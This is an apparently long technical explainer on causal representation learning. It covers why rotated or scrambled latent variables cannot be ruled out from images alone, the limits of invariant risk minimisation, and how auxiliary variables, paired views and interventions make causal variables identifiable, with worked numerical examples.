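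Spirtes's particles raise the same puzzle for causal variables. If the positions are 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, from 2 to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6, so it looks complicated to someone who thinks in terms of C and D. But changing only C, from 7 to 4, moves the first particle from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4, so it looks complicated to someone who thinks in terms of positions. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result to linear structural equation models in general. He also considers how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose between such descriptions.

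The argument from intervention is that the particles are in different places, so changing C alone would require perfectly matched changes in both places at once. Spirtes accepts that positions seem the more natural variables here, but doubts that the argument helps much in the sciences that rely on causal inference. For example, a country's output and its inflation do not occupy separate places. A drug could also change total cholesterol without changing the difference between the two kinds, and the sum and the difference would then be the natural variables for describing its effect.

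In the illness example, simplicity favours X₁ and X₂, whose graph with Y is a chain of two arrows. When the same system is described with U and V, the graph has a loop, because Y depends on U and V, and both contain the symptom, which depends on Y. But a simple description of past data helps with the next environment only if the next change is also simple in those variables.

Some philosophers, including David Lewis and Theodore Sider, hold that certain properties are objectively natural, namely those that would appear in a final physics. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, objects that nobody has a final physics, and that biologists could use one only if every biological property reduced to physical ones. Robert Batterman defends a version closer to scientific practice. He argues that a theorem of statistical physics gives us reason to treat certain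 quantities, at scales between the atom and the whole object, as natural kinds. Rice replies that most sciences have no such theorem.

Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023), in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, make a more modest claim about nature's contribution. They point to general facts about our world that make causal reasoning possible. For example, many variables are independent of one another, and the large-scale behaviour of many systems hardly depends on their microscopic details. That is why we can speak of heating a gas without specifying what each molecule does. Such facts explain why some coarse variables work and others fail, but they do not single out one correct set of variables.

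Other philosophers put more weight on our purposes. Dong treats variable choice as highly pragmatic and would replace the question "Is X a cause?" with whether we should use X as a cause in a particular kind of study. Woodward recommends choosing variables to suit our goals. For causal explanation, he favours variables that have unambiguous effects, that we could in principle change independently of one another, and whose relations remain stable when background conditions change. Rice adds that scientists can choose only among variables they have the data and methods to use, so they can usually claim only to have found the best of those available.

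Woodward's approach seems the most useful for testing invariance. Once we have named a target and the changes that might occur, it is a matter of fact which variables have a stable relation to that target. But the answer may differ for another set of changes. With the original figures, a clinic that prescribes a single diet to patients with the same mixture of HDL and LDL can safely predict heart disease from total cholesterol, but it needs to measure HDL and LDL separately if it also prescribes a diet with the opposite effect on that mixture.

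## Why can neither raw data nor invariance alone reveal the causal variables?

In the illness example, the analyst had the wrong columns but could compute the right ones from them with simple arithmetic. With photographs, an encoder has to find the variables, and it needs a training objective. One option is to train it on the images alone to find a few separate sources that could have produced them. Another is to train it to predict a target in several environments and keep only the features that predict it in the same way in all of them.

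### Rotating independent variables

Looking for separate sources should be easiest when the latent variables are independent of one another. Suppose that two independent latent variables, S₁ and S₂, generate each image, and that both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

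R₁ = (S₁ + S₂)/√2

R₂ = (S₂ − S₁)/√2

R₁ and R₂ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. If g is the function that turns S₁ and S₂ into an image, we can define another function that rotates R₁ and R₂ back and then applies g. The two models generate the same images with the same frequencies, so we can't tell from any number of images which model is right. But changing S₁ alone changes both R₁ and R₂.

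In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) trace this problem back to factor analysis and explain how independent component analysis avoids it when the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian. For example, two independent variables that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on one corner, so a point with an extreme value of one new variable must have a value near zero for the other. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, which shows that they are not the original sources. Linear independent component analysis can recover non-Gaussian sources up to their order and scale.

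A camera mixes its sources nonlinearly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Part of the reason is that for any two variables, we can construct a function of both that is independent of the first. For example, given two neighbouring pixels, we can express the second pixel's brightness as a percentile among all images in which the first pixel has the same brightness. This percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever the first pixel's brightness, so it is independent of that brightness. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that independence alone would therefore let us count any observed variable as one of the sources, which is absurd.

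### The impossibility theorem

The rotation trick also works for variables that are not Gaussian. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, give a recipe for any independent continuous variables:

1. Replace each variable by the probability of a value at or below it, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
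2. Stretch each uniform variable into a Gaussian one.
3. Rotate the Gaussian variables.
4. Undo the stretching, and then undo the first step.

The new variables have the same joint distribution as the original ones. Suppose both original latent variables are uniform and have the values 0.9 and 0.5 in some image. Converting them to Gaussian values gives 1.28 and 0, rotating those gives 0.91 and −0.91, and converting back to uniform values gives 0.82 and 0.18. If the first original variable drops to 0.5 and the second stays the same, both new values become 0.5.

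Locatello and colleagues prove that whenever there are at least two independent latent variables, infinitely many transformations like this make every new variable depend on every old one. An encoder is disentangled if each of its outputs responds to only one latent variable. An encoder that is disentangled with respect to the old variables is therefore entangled with respect to the new ones, and we cannot tell from the images which set is real.

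The theorem covers independent latent variables, but latent variables that depend on each other are not identifiable in general either. A structural causal model computes all its latent variables from independent noise terms, and an unrestricted mixing function can include this computation. A model with no arrows between its latent variables can therefore produce the same images.

An encoder may still find the right variables. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that real images may have structure the theorem ignores, and that training may favour some solutions over others. But the result then depends on whether the method's biases match the world, which has to be checked separately.

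Locatello and colleagues tested this for the six leading methods of the time. All were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a few numbers and redraw the image from them. Each variant also encouraged disentanglement, usually by pushing the numbers to be independent. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images of simple objects, using six strengths of this push and 50 random seeds, which set the starting point of training. Because they knew the true latent variables, they could score how well each model had separated them.

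The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in these scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. It would also have been hard to pick out the good runs without the true variables, because measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructs its images, showed no clear relation to the scores. Settings that worked well on one dataset matched or beat a random choice on another only 59 per cent of the time, even when the same score was used for both.

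Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that models with better scores needed fewer examples to learn a later task. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because few of their models had separated the variables well. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since newer networks may tend to learn different representations. The theorem, however, still applies to any method that uses only images from a single unchanging source.

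### Learning an invariant representation

Several environments and a target to predict provide more information than images alone. Invariant causal prediction uses both, but it searches subsets of given columns, which makes no sense for pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning a representation instead.

They give the example of a network that tells cows from camels. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the network may learn to recognise grass and then miss a cow on a beach. But if 80 per cent of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90 per cent in another, the difference shows that grass is an unstable sign. A cow's shape should be equally informative in both countries.

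Invariant risk minimisation looks for an encoder Φ and a predictor w that

minimise the sum over environments of Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ),

provided that in every environment e, no other predictor on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

Here w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w, and Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. For squared error, the condition means that the average target value for a given encoder output is the same in every environment where that output occurs.

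This fixes the problem with U and V, the sum and difference of exposure and symptom score. If we allow only linear encoders and predictors, exactly three predictions satisfy the condition in the two environments:

| Prediction of Y | Error in first environment | Error in second environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 17 |
| U + V, which is 2X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| −V, which is X₂ − X₁ | 2 | 8 |

The method chooses U + V because it has the lowest total error, and so it finds the causal relation that invariant causal prediction missed.

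This success partly depends on the variances in the example. The prediction −V satisfies the condition only because U₁ and U₂, the noise terms of exposure and symptom, have equal variances in each environment (1 in the first and 4 in the second). If the noise in the illness had variance 10 instead of 1, U + V would have an error of 10 in both environments, while −V would still have errors of 2 and 8. The method would then select −V, which mixes a cause with an effect. A third environment that changed the variance of only U₁ or only U₂ would rule out −V.

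The condition is also hard to impose on a neural network, because checking it requires finding the best predictor in every environment each time the encoder changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, which minimises

the sum over environments of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²

Φ now outputs the prediction itself. The second term is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error, and λ is this term's weight.

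### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the simpler version on Colored MNIST, a modified collection of handwritten digits. They labelled each digit by whether it was below 5, then flipped the label at random in 25 per cent of cases, so no classifier can exceed 75 per cent accuracy from shape alone. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label in 80 per cent of cases in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test environment. A network that minimises its training error should rely on colour and therefore perform poorly in the test environment.

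| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The improvement from 17 to 67 per cent is large, but Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the settings for invariant risk minimisation were chosen partly by their accuracy in the test environment, which nobody could do for a truly new environment. When they drew the settings at random, the method still clearly beat ordinary training on this task. But choosing a trained network by its results in the training environments would have selected one that did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting zero.

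### Why the method can fail

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear encoders, invariance across enough sufficiently different training environments extends to all the environments they consider. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear encoders.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model in which some latent features, like the shape of a cow, have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, like the background, have a relation that varies. In the linear case, invariant risk minimization finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more training environments than varying features, apart from some degenerate cases.

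Suppose we build a false invariant feature as a weighted sum of the varying ones. Its best coefficient must be the same in every training environment, which gives one equation per environment and one unknown weight per varying feature. With ten environments and 50 varying features, we can solve the equations. The resulting predictor satisfies the invariance condition and has a lower training error than the truly invariant one, because it uses more information about the label. Photographs probably have far more varying features than any dataset has training environments.

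In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that keeps only the invariant features for inputs like those in the training environments, and keeps everything for other inputs. It passes the simpler version's test almost perfectly, since hardly any training examples are of the second kind. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it gives the same predictions as ordinary training on nearly every input, and if the misleading correlations have reversed, it can be wrong almost every time. This proves that a bad solution exists which the objective hardly penalises, but not that training will find it.

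Kamath and colleagues found a failure that needs only two yes-or-no features, standing for shape and colour. They coded the features and the label as +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label in 10 per cent of cases everywhere, and colour disagrees in 20 per cent of cases in one training environment and 25 per cent in the other. In the new environment, colour disagrees in 90 per cent of cases. The errors below are half the average squared error:

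| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariant risk minimisation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simpler version, with the condition enforced exactly | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simpler version does worse than ordinary training in the new environment, even though shape is the better guide in both training environments. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, the simpler version predicts 0.29. The true average label in such cases is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second, so the prediction is too low in both, and the same prediction corresponds to a different average label in each. When both features point to +1, the prediction of 0.96 is slightly too high in both environments. The two errors cancel in the test, which checks only whether scaling all the predictions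 together would help. Adding more environments in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28 per cent of the time does not change the solution.

The failure was milder with neural networks on real coloured digits, where the simpler version did about as well as ordinary training. The full method also has a weakness. Random sampling makes every relation differ slightly between finite datasets, so demanding exact invariance may leave only the useless prediction of zero.

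Other tests were also discouraging. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to another task with coloured digits and found no improvement over ordinary training, although removing the colour solved the task perfectly. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had proposed invariant risk minimisation with two colleagues, later compared methods for handling new environments. According to Kamath and colleagues, ordinary training with current networks and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) matched the state of the art in that comparison. The tests by Nastl and Hardt on tabular data in 2024 gave similar results.

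On this evidence, ordinary training is still the sensible default for a new environment. Later researchers have built on invariant risk minimisation's clear definition of an invariant representation, which has lasted better than the method itself.

Kamath and colleagues also asked when invariance in the training environments extends to new ones. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 determines the environment, and the data distribution changes continuously with that number. They constructed a case in which testing every setting below one quarter does not reveal which relations are invariant over the whole range. If the distribution instead follows a single analytic formula, whose behaviour on any small interval determines it everywhere, then almost any two settings are enough when the inputs and outputs take finitely many values. Invariance in the training environments is therefore much stronger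 evidence of invariance in a new one when we have reason to think the same formula governs both.

### What perfect prediction leaves undetermined

Suppose all these problems were solved and we had a predictor that worked in every environment. Bing and colleagues asked whether its encoder would have found the causal variables.

The assumed conditions are nearly ideal. Latent variables Z₁, …, Z_d affect a target Y through a function f, with independent noise added, and the analyst observes Y directly. The mixing function g is invertible and the same in every environment. The analyst also has unlimited data from infinitely many environments, across which hard interventions set all the latent variables to every possible combination of values. No environment intervenes on Y.

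The minimax result for given variables carries over to this setting. The best predictor in the worst case first recovers the latent variables from the image and then applies f. Writing g⁻¹ for the inverse of g, this is the combined function f ∘ g⁻¹, and any other function from possible images to predictions has a larger worst-case error. However, only the combination is unique. For any invertible map Ψ,

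f ∘ g⁻¹ = (f ∘ Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ ∘ g⁻¹)

We can insert Ψ after the encoder and undo it at the start of the predictor, and every prediction stays the same.

Suppose exposure Z₁ and age Z₂ affect an illness by Y := 2Z₁ + Z₂ + noise. One encoder outputs Z₁ and Z₂, and its predictor doubles the first output and adds the second. Another encoder outputs the sum Z₁ + Z₂ and the difference Z₁ − Z₂, and its predictor adds 1.5 times the sum to 0.5 times the difference. If Z₁ is 3 and Z₂ is 4, the first predictor computes 6 + 4 and the second computes 10.5 − 0.5, so both predict 10. They agree for all other values, including any that an intervention might produce. Testing the predictions in more environments therefore cannot show which encoder has found exposure and age.

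Arjovsky and colleagues used the same freedom to simplify their method. Since they could adjust the encoder to suit almost any predictor, they fixed the predictor at 1. The encoder then outputs only the prediction, here the single number 2Z₁ + Z₂. This number predicts Y just as well, but we cannot recover exposure and age from it.

### Why a linear mechanism is not enough

Bing and colleagues prove that Ψ can be nonlinear even when the target's mechanism is linear and only linear predictors are allowed. A linear Ψ would have been a good start, because the encoder could then scramble the variables only into weighted sums.

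In the simplest case, the target Y depends on Z₁ alone. If an encoder outputs Z₁ and Z₂³, a linear predictor can still predict Y by giving the second output zero weight, so predicting Y cannot distinguish Z₂ from its cube.

The same problem arises when the target depends on every latent variable. For Y := 2Z₁ + Z₂ + noise, we can describe each pair of values by two combinations:

A = 2Z₁ + Z₂

B = Z₁ − 2Z₂

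A and B correspond to perpendicular directions in the plane of Z₁ and Z₂, and only A affects the prediction. An encoder that outputs A and B³ works perfectly with a linear predictor, although neither output is exposure or age, and B³ is not a weighted sum of them.

With d latent variables, a linear mechanism's prediction depends on only one direction in the latent space. Changing the latent variables along any of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to it leaves the prediction the same, so the encoder can transform those d − 1 dimensions in any invertible way. With ten latent variables, the target constrains one dimension and leaves nine free. Bing and colleagues note that every dimension would need such a constraint, for example from at least as many targets as latent variables.

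Their result concerns what we can learn from predicting Y. The images also change between environments, and an objective based only on prediction error does not use all the information in those changes. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, show that invariance can identify groups of latent variables under further conditions. The analyst must know which sets of data share an invariant property, the property must fail for any representation that includes a variable from outside the group, and the encoder must keep enough information about the data. The group is then block-identifiable, meaning that the encoder separates it from the other latent variables but may still mix the variables within it. For instance, the encoder could separate exposure and age from the lighting in a photograph but output the sum and difference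 of exposure and age instead of each variable.

### When prediction needs causal variables

Bing and colleagues point out that this ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants robust predictions of Y. If a clinic takes a photograph after a patient's exposure has changed, both encoders lead to the same correct prediction. In practice, the training data would also need to cover the relevant range, because a nonlinear function learned on one range of images may be wrong outside it.

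Predicting the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out requires knowing how the intervention would change the variables the analyst has. Raising exposure by 1 while holding age fixed raises the expected severity by 2. An analyst who has the sum and difference of exposure and age, and takes the sum to be exposure, would raise the sum by 1, hold the difference fixed and predict an increase of 1.5. That is correct for raising exposure and age by half a unit each, but not for raising exposure alone. To get the right answer, the analyst has to know that raising exposure by 1 raises both the sum and the difference by 1.

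A new target can cause a similar problem, as the second disease did for total cholesterol. An encoder that outputs only the predicted severity gives the same number to a patient with exposure 3 and age 4 as to one with exposure 4 and age 2, so it is no use for predicting a disease that depends only on age. A new predictor could use either of the two-number encoders, because both retain the necessary information.

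Even an encoder that outputs exposure and age separately is not enough to predict the effect of every intervention. If people's exposure rises as they get older, ageing affects the illness both directly and through exposure, so predicting its total effect also requires knowing that the causal graph has an arrow from age to exposure. Yao and colleagues argue that finding the variables and finding the graph require different assumptions. The invariance that identifies the variables need not be causal, whereas learning the arrows often requires explicitly causal assumptions, such as access to interventions.

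## What extra information makes causal variables recoverable?

The theorems that guarantee recovery of the latent variables all require extra information, such as a second image of the same scene or data from interventions. Images from a single environment are not enough to determine the latent variables, and neither is a predictor that works in every environment. The definition of recovery also differs from theorem to theorem.

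### Grades of recovery

Suppose the latent variables are a heater's power and a room's temperature, and an encoder outputs two numbers. It could recover the variables to any of four grades:

- Up to relabelling and rescaling. Each output is one of the variables, but in an unknown order and with unknown units and zero point. One output might be the temperature in Fahrenheit.
- Up to a separate function of each variable. Each output depends on only one variable but may distort it, as the cube of the temperature does.
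- Up to a linear map. Each output is a weighted sum of the variables, such as power plus temperature.
- By block. The encoder separates power and temperature from other variables, such as the lighting, but may mix the two in any invertible way.

The first grade implies the other three. Yao and colleagues prove that a stronger assumption about the mixing function can also raise the grade. For example, if the true and learned mixing functions are both polynomials of the same degree, any remaining distortion must be linear.

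When the mixing function is unrestricted, interventions can at best identify each causal variable up to an invertible function. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that if we replace each variable by an invertible function of itself, every intervention on the old variables corresponds to an intervention on the same number of new variables that has the same effect on the data. An analyst who has identified temperature only in this sense cannot say by how many degrees an intervention will warm the room. But the strength of the arrow from power to temperature is the same in every equivalent solution, if we define strength as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution and the one that would result from cutting the arrow.

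The causal graph can also be recovered to different degrees. Some methods recover every arrow, while others recover only which variables are upstream of which. If a heater warms a room and the warm room melts some ice, the weaker methods can show that the heater is upstream of the ice, but not whether the heater also melts the ice directly.

### Auxiliary variables

An auxiliary variable is anything recorded alongside each image, such as the time of day, a label or the environment. It can let us rule out the rotated variables R₁ = (S₁ + S₂)/√2 and R₂ = (S₂ − S₁)/√2, which we couldn't do with any number of images from one environment. Suppose that at night S₁ and S₂ are still independent, but the variance of S₁ rises from 1 to 4 while that of S₂ stays at 1. The covariance of R₁ and R₂ is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent. If we assume that the true latent variables are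 independent both by day and by night, R₁ and R₂ are not the true ones.

This calculation used a linear rotation, but a similar argument works when the mixing function is nonlinear. A mixing function stretches some regions of the latent space and squeezes others, which changes the density of the data. The stretching is the same for every value a of the auxiliary variable, so it cancels if we compare a with a reference value a₀:

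p(x given a) / p(x given a₀) = p(s given a) / p(s given a₀)

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the log ratio of the latent densities under two values of an auxiliary variable is central to many separate identifiability proofs. In the paper's main example, changing the auxiliary variable multiplies the latent density by the exponential of a weighted sum of the latent variables, so the log ratio is a weighted sum plus a constant. Two models that fit the data must give every image the same ratio, so each value of the auxiliary variable after the first gives one linear equation connecting the two models' latent variables. With d latent variables and d + 1 sufficiently different values, these equations determine one set of latent variables from the other up to a linear map.

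We can again use independence to get from a linear map to the individual variables. If the latent variables are independent for each value of a, and their variances change by different factors, we can recover them up to relabelling and rescaling. But causal variables are usually not independent within an environment. The heater warms the room both by day and by night, so a method that requires independent outputs would find something other than power and temperature.

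Recovering the latent variables also does not tell us how they will be distributed in a new environment. Yi and colleagues prove that if two models agree on the observed values of a, they also agree on a new value if and only if their log ratios still match at that value. To ensure that the ratios match, we need an assumption about how the new environment acts on the latent variables.

### Paired views

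Suppose we photograph each scene twice, with the furniture in the same place but with different lighting. We train an encoder to give the same output for both photographs and to keep as much information as it can. The output can depend only on the furniture, because if it depended on the lighting, it would differ within some pairs. Since it keeps all the information about the furniture, it is an invertible function of the furniture's positions, so the encoder recovers the shared variables as a block. According to Yao and colleagues, Julius von Kügelgen and others proved this result for pairs of views in 2021.

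The encoder does not recover the lighting, because it could output the lamp's brightness minus the position of a chair without losing any information. The encoder can separate the lighting from the furniture only if the two are independent and it retains all the information in the image.

Combining several kinds of pairs can split a block. If the table and chair stay the same in one kind of pair, and the table and lighting in another, the table is the only variable that stays the same in both. The analyst has to know which photographs belong together, but not which variables they share.

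The main difficulty is getting the second view. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* that unpaired data are more realistic in fields such as biology. Measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a treatment.

### One intervention on each latent variable

Squires and colleagues instead compare whole environments, without matching any individual observations. They assume that the latent variables affect one another linearly and that the mixing function is linear. They use perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its parents but, unlike hard ones, may leave it random. We can follow the argument with two variables, the heater's power H and the temperature T, each measured from its average:

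H := U_H

T := H + U_T

Both noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1. The analyst sees only two sensor readings, and does not know the formulas that produce them:

X₁ = H + T

X₂ = H + 2T

In a second environment, somebody varies the heater less, so that U_H has variance ¼. In a third, a separate machine sets the temperature at random with variance 1, whatever the heater is doing. The sensors then give these figures:

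| | Variance of X₁ | Variance of X₂ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Intervention on heater | 2 | 6.25 | 3.5 |
| Intervention on temperature | 2 | 5 | 3 |

A Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−Q/2), where Q is a quadratic expression that we get by inverting the covariance matrix:

Q₁ = 13X₁² − 16X₁X₂ + 5X₂²

Q₂ = 25X₁² − 28X₁X₂ + 8X₂²

Q₃ = 5X₁² − 6X₁X₂ + 2X₂²

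Written in terms of the latent variables, Q has one term for each mechanism, which is the square of its noise divided by the variance of that noise. So Q₁ is H² + (T − H)², and Q₂ is 4H² + (T − H)². The intervention on the heater changed only one term, and subtraction removes the other:

Q₂ − Q₁ = 3H²

The analyst can compute the same difference from the sensor readings:

Q₂ − Q₁ = 12X₁² − 12X₁X₂ + 3X₂² = 3(2X₁ − X₂)²

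So the heater's power is 2X₁ − X₂, up to sign and scale.

The analyst finds the temperature by using its independence from the heater in the third environment. In that environment, the covariance between 2X₁ − X₂ and a weighted sum aX₁ + bX₂ is a(2 × 2 − 3) + b(2 × 3 − 5), which is a + b. This is zero only if b = −a, so the temperature is X₂ − X₁, again up to sign and scale.

The graph can also be recovered. Without an intervention, the two recovered variables have a covariance of 1, so there is an arrow between them. The arrow runs from heater to temperature, because intervening on the heater lowered the variance of the temperature from 2 to 1.25, while intervening on the temperature left the variance of the heater's power at 1.

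The analyst did not need to know which environment was which. If the target of an intervention has no parents, the difference in Q is a multiple of a single square. For the temperature, the difference is T² − (T − H)² = H(2T − H), which is not a multiple of a single square. With more variables, the method finds those without parents first and then works down the graph.

Squires and colleagues prove that with d latent variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough, together with data from an environment without interventions. In the worst case, all d interventions are necessary. For example, without the intervention on temperature T, a model whose latent variables are H and T − H, with no arrow between them, fits the other two environments perfectly. An intervention that only made the temperature noisier would not rule this model out, because T − H would become noisier too.

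### Nonlinear mixing

When the mixing function is nonlinear, von Kügelgen and colleagues use ratios of densities instead of differences in Q. The ratio of an image's density in the second environment to its density in the first depends only on H. Suppose another encoder, with outputs Z₁ and Z₂, also fits the data, and only the mechanism of Z₁ changes between these environments. Then the same ratio depends only on Z₁. If the ratio always rises or always falls as H increases, H must be a function of Z₁ alone. A similar but longer argument, using the perfect intervention on T, shows that T is a function of Z₂ alone.

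The rival encoder might also match the interventions to the wrong variables. To rule this out, von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the original and altered mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other, which extends the independent causal mechanisms principle to interventions. With two variables, three environments are then enough to recover the graph and each variable up to a separate function.

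For any number of variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each, so ten variables need 20 environments. The analyst must also know which pairs of environments share a target. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that this is reasonable if someone runs the same experimental set-up at two settings. But Ng, Xie and colleagues prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2025) that, for interventions on single variables, knowing which ones share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from the variables' names. Since those names are arbitrary, calling the interventions "unknown" slightly overstates how little the analyst needs to know.

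Recovering only the causal graph can require less information than recovering the variables. In *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, Jiang and Aragam (2023) give conditions under which at most one unknown intervention per latent variable is enough to recover the graph. They do not assume linearity or a known number of latent variables.

Yao and colleagues also describe a method by Burak Varıcı and others that uses the score, which is the slope of the log density with respect to each latent variable. An intervention on one variable changes the score only for that variable and its parents, so the method can search for a representation in which the fewest scores change. When the mixing is linear, the method can also handle interventions on several variables at once, if the combinations of targets vary enough.

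### Soft interventions

Many real interventions are soft. For example, a drug may reduce the activity of a gene without disconnecting it from the genes that regulate it. Soft interventions cannot fully distinguish a variable from a mixture of that variable and its parents. In the heater example, suppose we replace the temperature T with T′ = T − ½H. Any soft intervention on T is also a soft intervention on T′, and an intervention on the heater does not change the mechanism of T′. The two descriptions therefore fit equally well in every environment.

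Ng and colleagues study what one can recover when interventions may be soft, may affect several variables at once and may have unknown targets. They allow a nonlinear mixing function but assume that each latent variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. Suppose T = f(H) plus noise, and T has no effects. The only term in the log density that contains T is then −(T − f(H))²/2, up to a constant factor. The second derivative of the log density with respect to T is therefore constant, and any third derivative that differentiates at least twice with respect to T is zero. This is generally not true of variables that have effects, so the learner can find a variable without effects, identify its parents, remove it and repeat. Ng and colleagues have a similar result for noise whose size depends on the parents.

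This recovers every arrow in the graph, and it recovers each variable up to a mixture with those of its parents that are also parents of all its children. For the temperature, which has no children, these parents include the heater, as the example of T′ requires. The method fails if every mechanism is linear, because all the third derivatives are then zero.

It also needs many environments. The proof requires eight sufficiently different environments for two connected variables, and about 240 for ten variables that are all connected. Perfect interventions are harder to carry out, but far fewer are needed.

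### Time series and sparse mechanisms

CITRIS, a method by Phillip Lippe and others that Yao and colleagues describe, recovers causal variables from video and a record of which variables somebody acted on at each step. Variables that nobody acted on keep the same distribution given the previous step, which distinguishes them from the others. If the actions vary enough, the method can separate each variable from the rest.

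The argument is simplest when variables affect one another only after a delay. If a camera records a room every second, the heater's power in one frame affects the temperature in later frames. With only one frame an hour, power and temperature seem to change together, and the learner also needs actions that cut these seemingly immediate effects.

Sébastien Lachapelle and others proposed mechanism sparsity, which uses the number of arrows instead. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a penalty on the connections in the learned model. An action that changes only the heater's power needs one arrow if the encoder outputs power and temperature, but two if it outputs their sum and difference. Preferring fewer arrows therefore favours the right variables.

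The method works only if mixing the variables adds arrows. If every action changed both power and temperature, and each of them affected both at the next step, their sum and difference would need no more arrows than the original variables. The method uses the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis to find variables, so it depends on that hypothesis being true.

### Restrictions on the mixing function

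Researchers can also restrict how the latent variables produce the data. One example that Li and colleagues list is the additive decoder, which builds an image as a weighted sum of pictures, each generated from its own block of latent variables. This restriction suits separate objects on a table better than it suits lighting, which changes how all the objects look.

Independent mechanism analysis applies the idea of independent mechanisms to the mixing function g itself. It treats each latent variable's influence on the data as a separate mechanism and requires these influences to point in perpendicular directions:

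∂g/∂sᵢ · ∂g/∂sⱼ = 0 for any two latent variables sᵢ and sⱼ

The motivation is that in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel, two directions chosen independently are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Suppose S₁ and S₂ are the independent Gaussians from before, with X₁ = 3S₁ and X₂ = S₂. Their influences on the data are (3, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. The influences of the rotated variables R₁ and R₂ are (3, 1)/√2 and (−3, 1)/√2. Their dot product is −4, not zero, so the condition rules them out. But if X₂ were 3S₂, the dot product would be zero and the rotated variables would satisfy the condition. So the condition excludes many false solutions, but not always all of them. The condition would also be wrong for two lamps that light the same wall, because both brighten many of the same pixels.

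If the latent variables are discrete, a single environment can be enough. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* considers yes-or-no latent variables, each of which affects only some of the measurements. A yes-or-no variable has no scale and cannot be rotated, so the number of possible confusions is finite. There are about 21 trillion ways to rename the 16 joint states of four such variables, but only 384 of them keep the variables separate, by reordering them or swapping "yes" with "no". If we also assume that "yes" shifts the measurements in a known direction, only the 24 possible orders remain.

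The proof first shows that each variable has enough measurements to rule out everything except such renamings. It then requires that no variable's set of measurements contains another's. A lamp that brightens every pixel in a photograph would violate this condition, because its set of pixels contains every other variable's. Since the data contain no interventions, the method recovers the causal graph only up to its equivalence class, so the direction of some arrows may remain undetermined.

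The routes compare as follows:

| Extra information | What excludes scrambled variables | What one recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable | Density ratios must match | Variables up to a linear map; up to relabelling and rescaling if they are also independent and their variances change differently |
| Paired views | Outputs must agree within a pair | The shared block |
| One perfect intervention per variable, all relations linear | Only one term of Q changes | Variables up to relabelling and rescaling, and the graph |
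| Two perfect interventions per variable, known pairs | Density ratio depends on one variable | Variables up to a separate function of each, and the graph |
| Many general environments, additive Gaussian noise | Third derivatives reveal which variables have no effects | Variables up to mixing with some parents, and the graph |
| Time series with known actions | Untouched variables keep their dynamics | Blocks, or single variables if actions vary enough |
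| Sparse mechanisms | Scrambling adds arrows | Depends on the graph |
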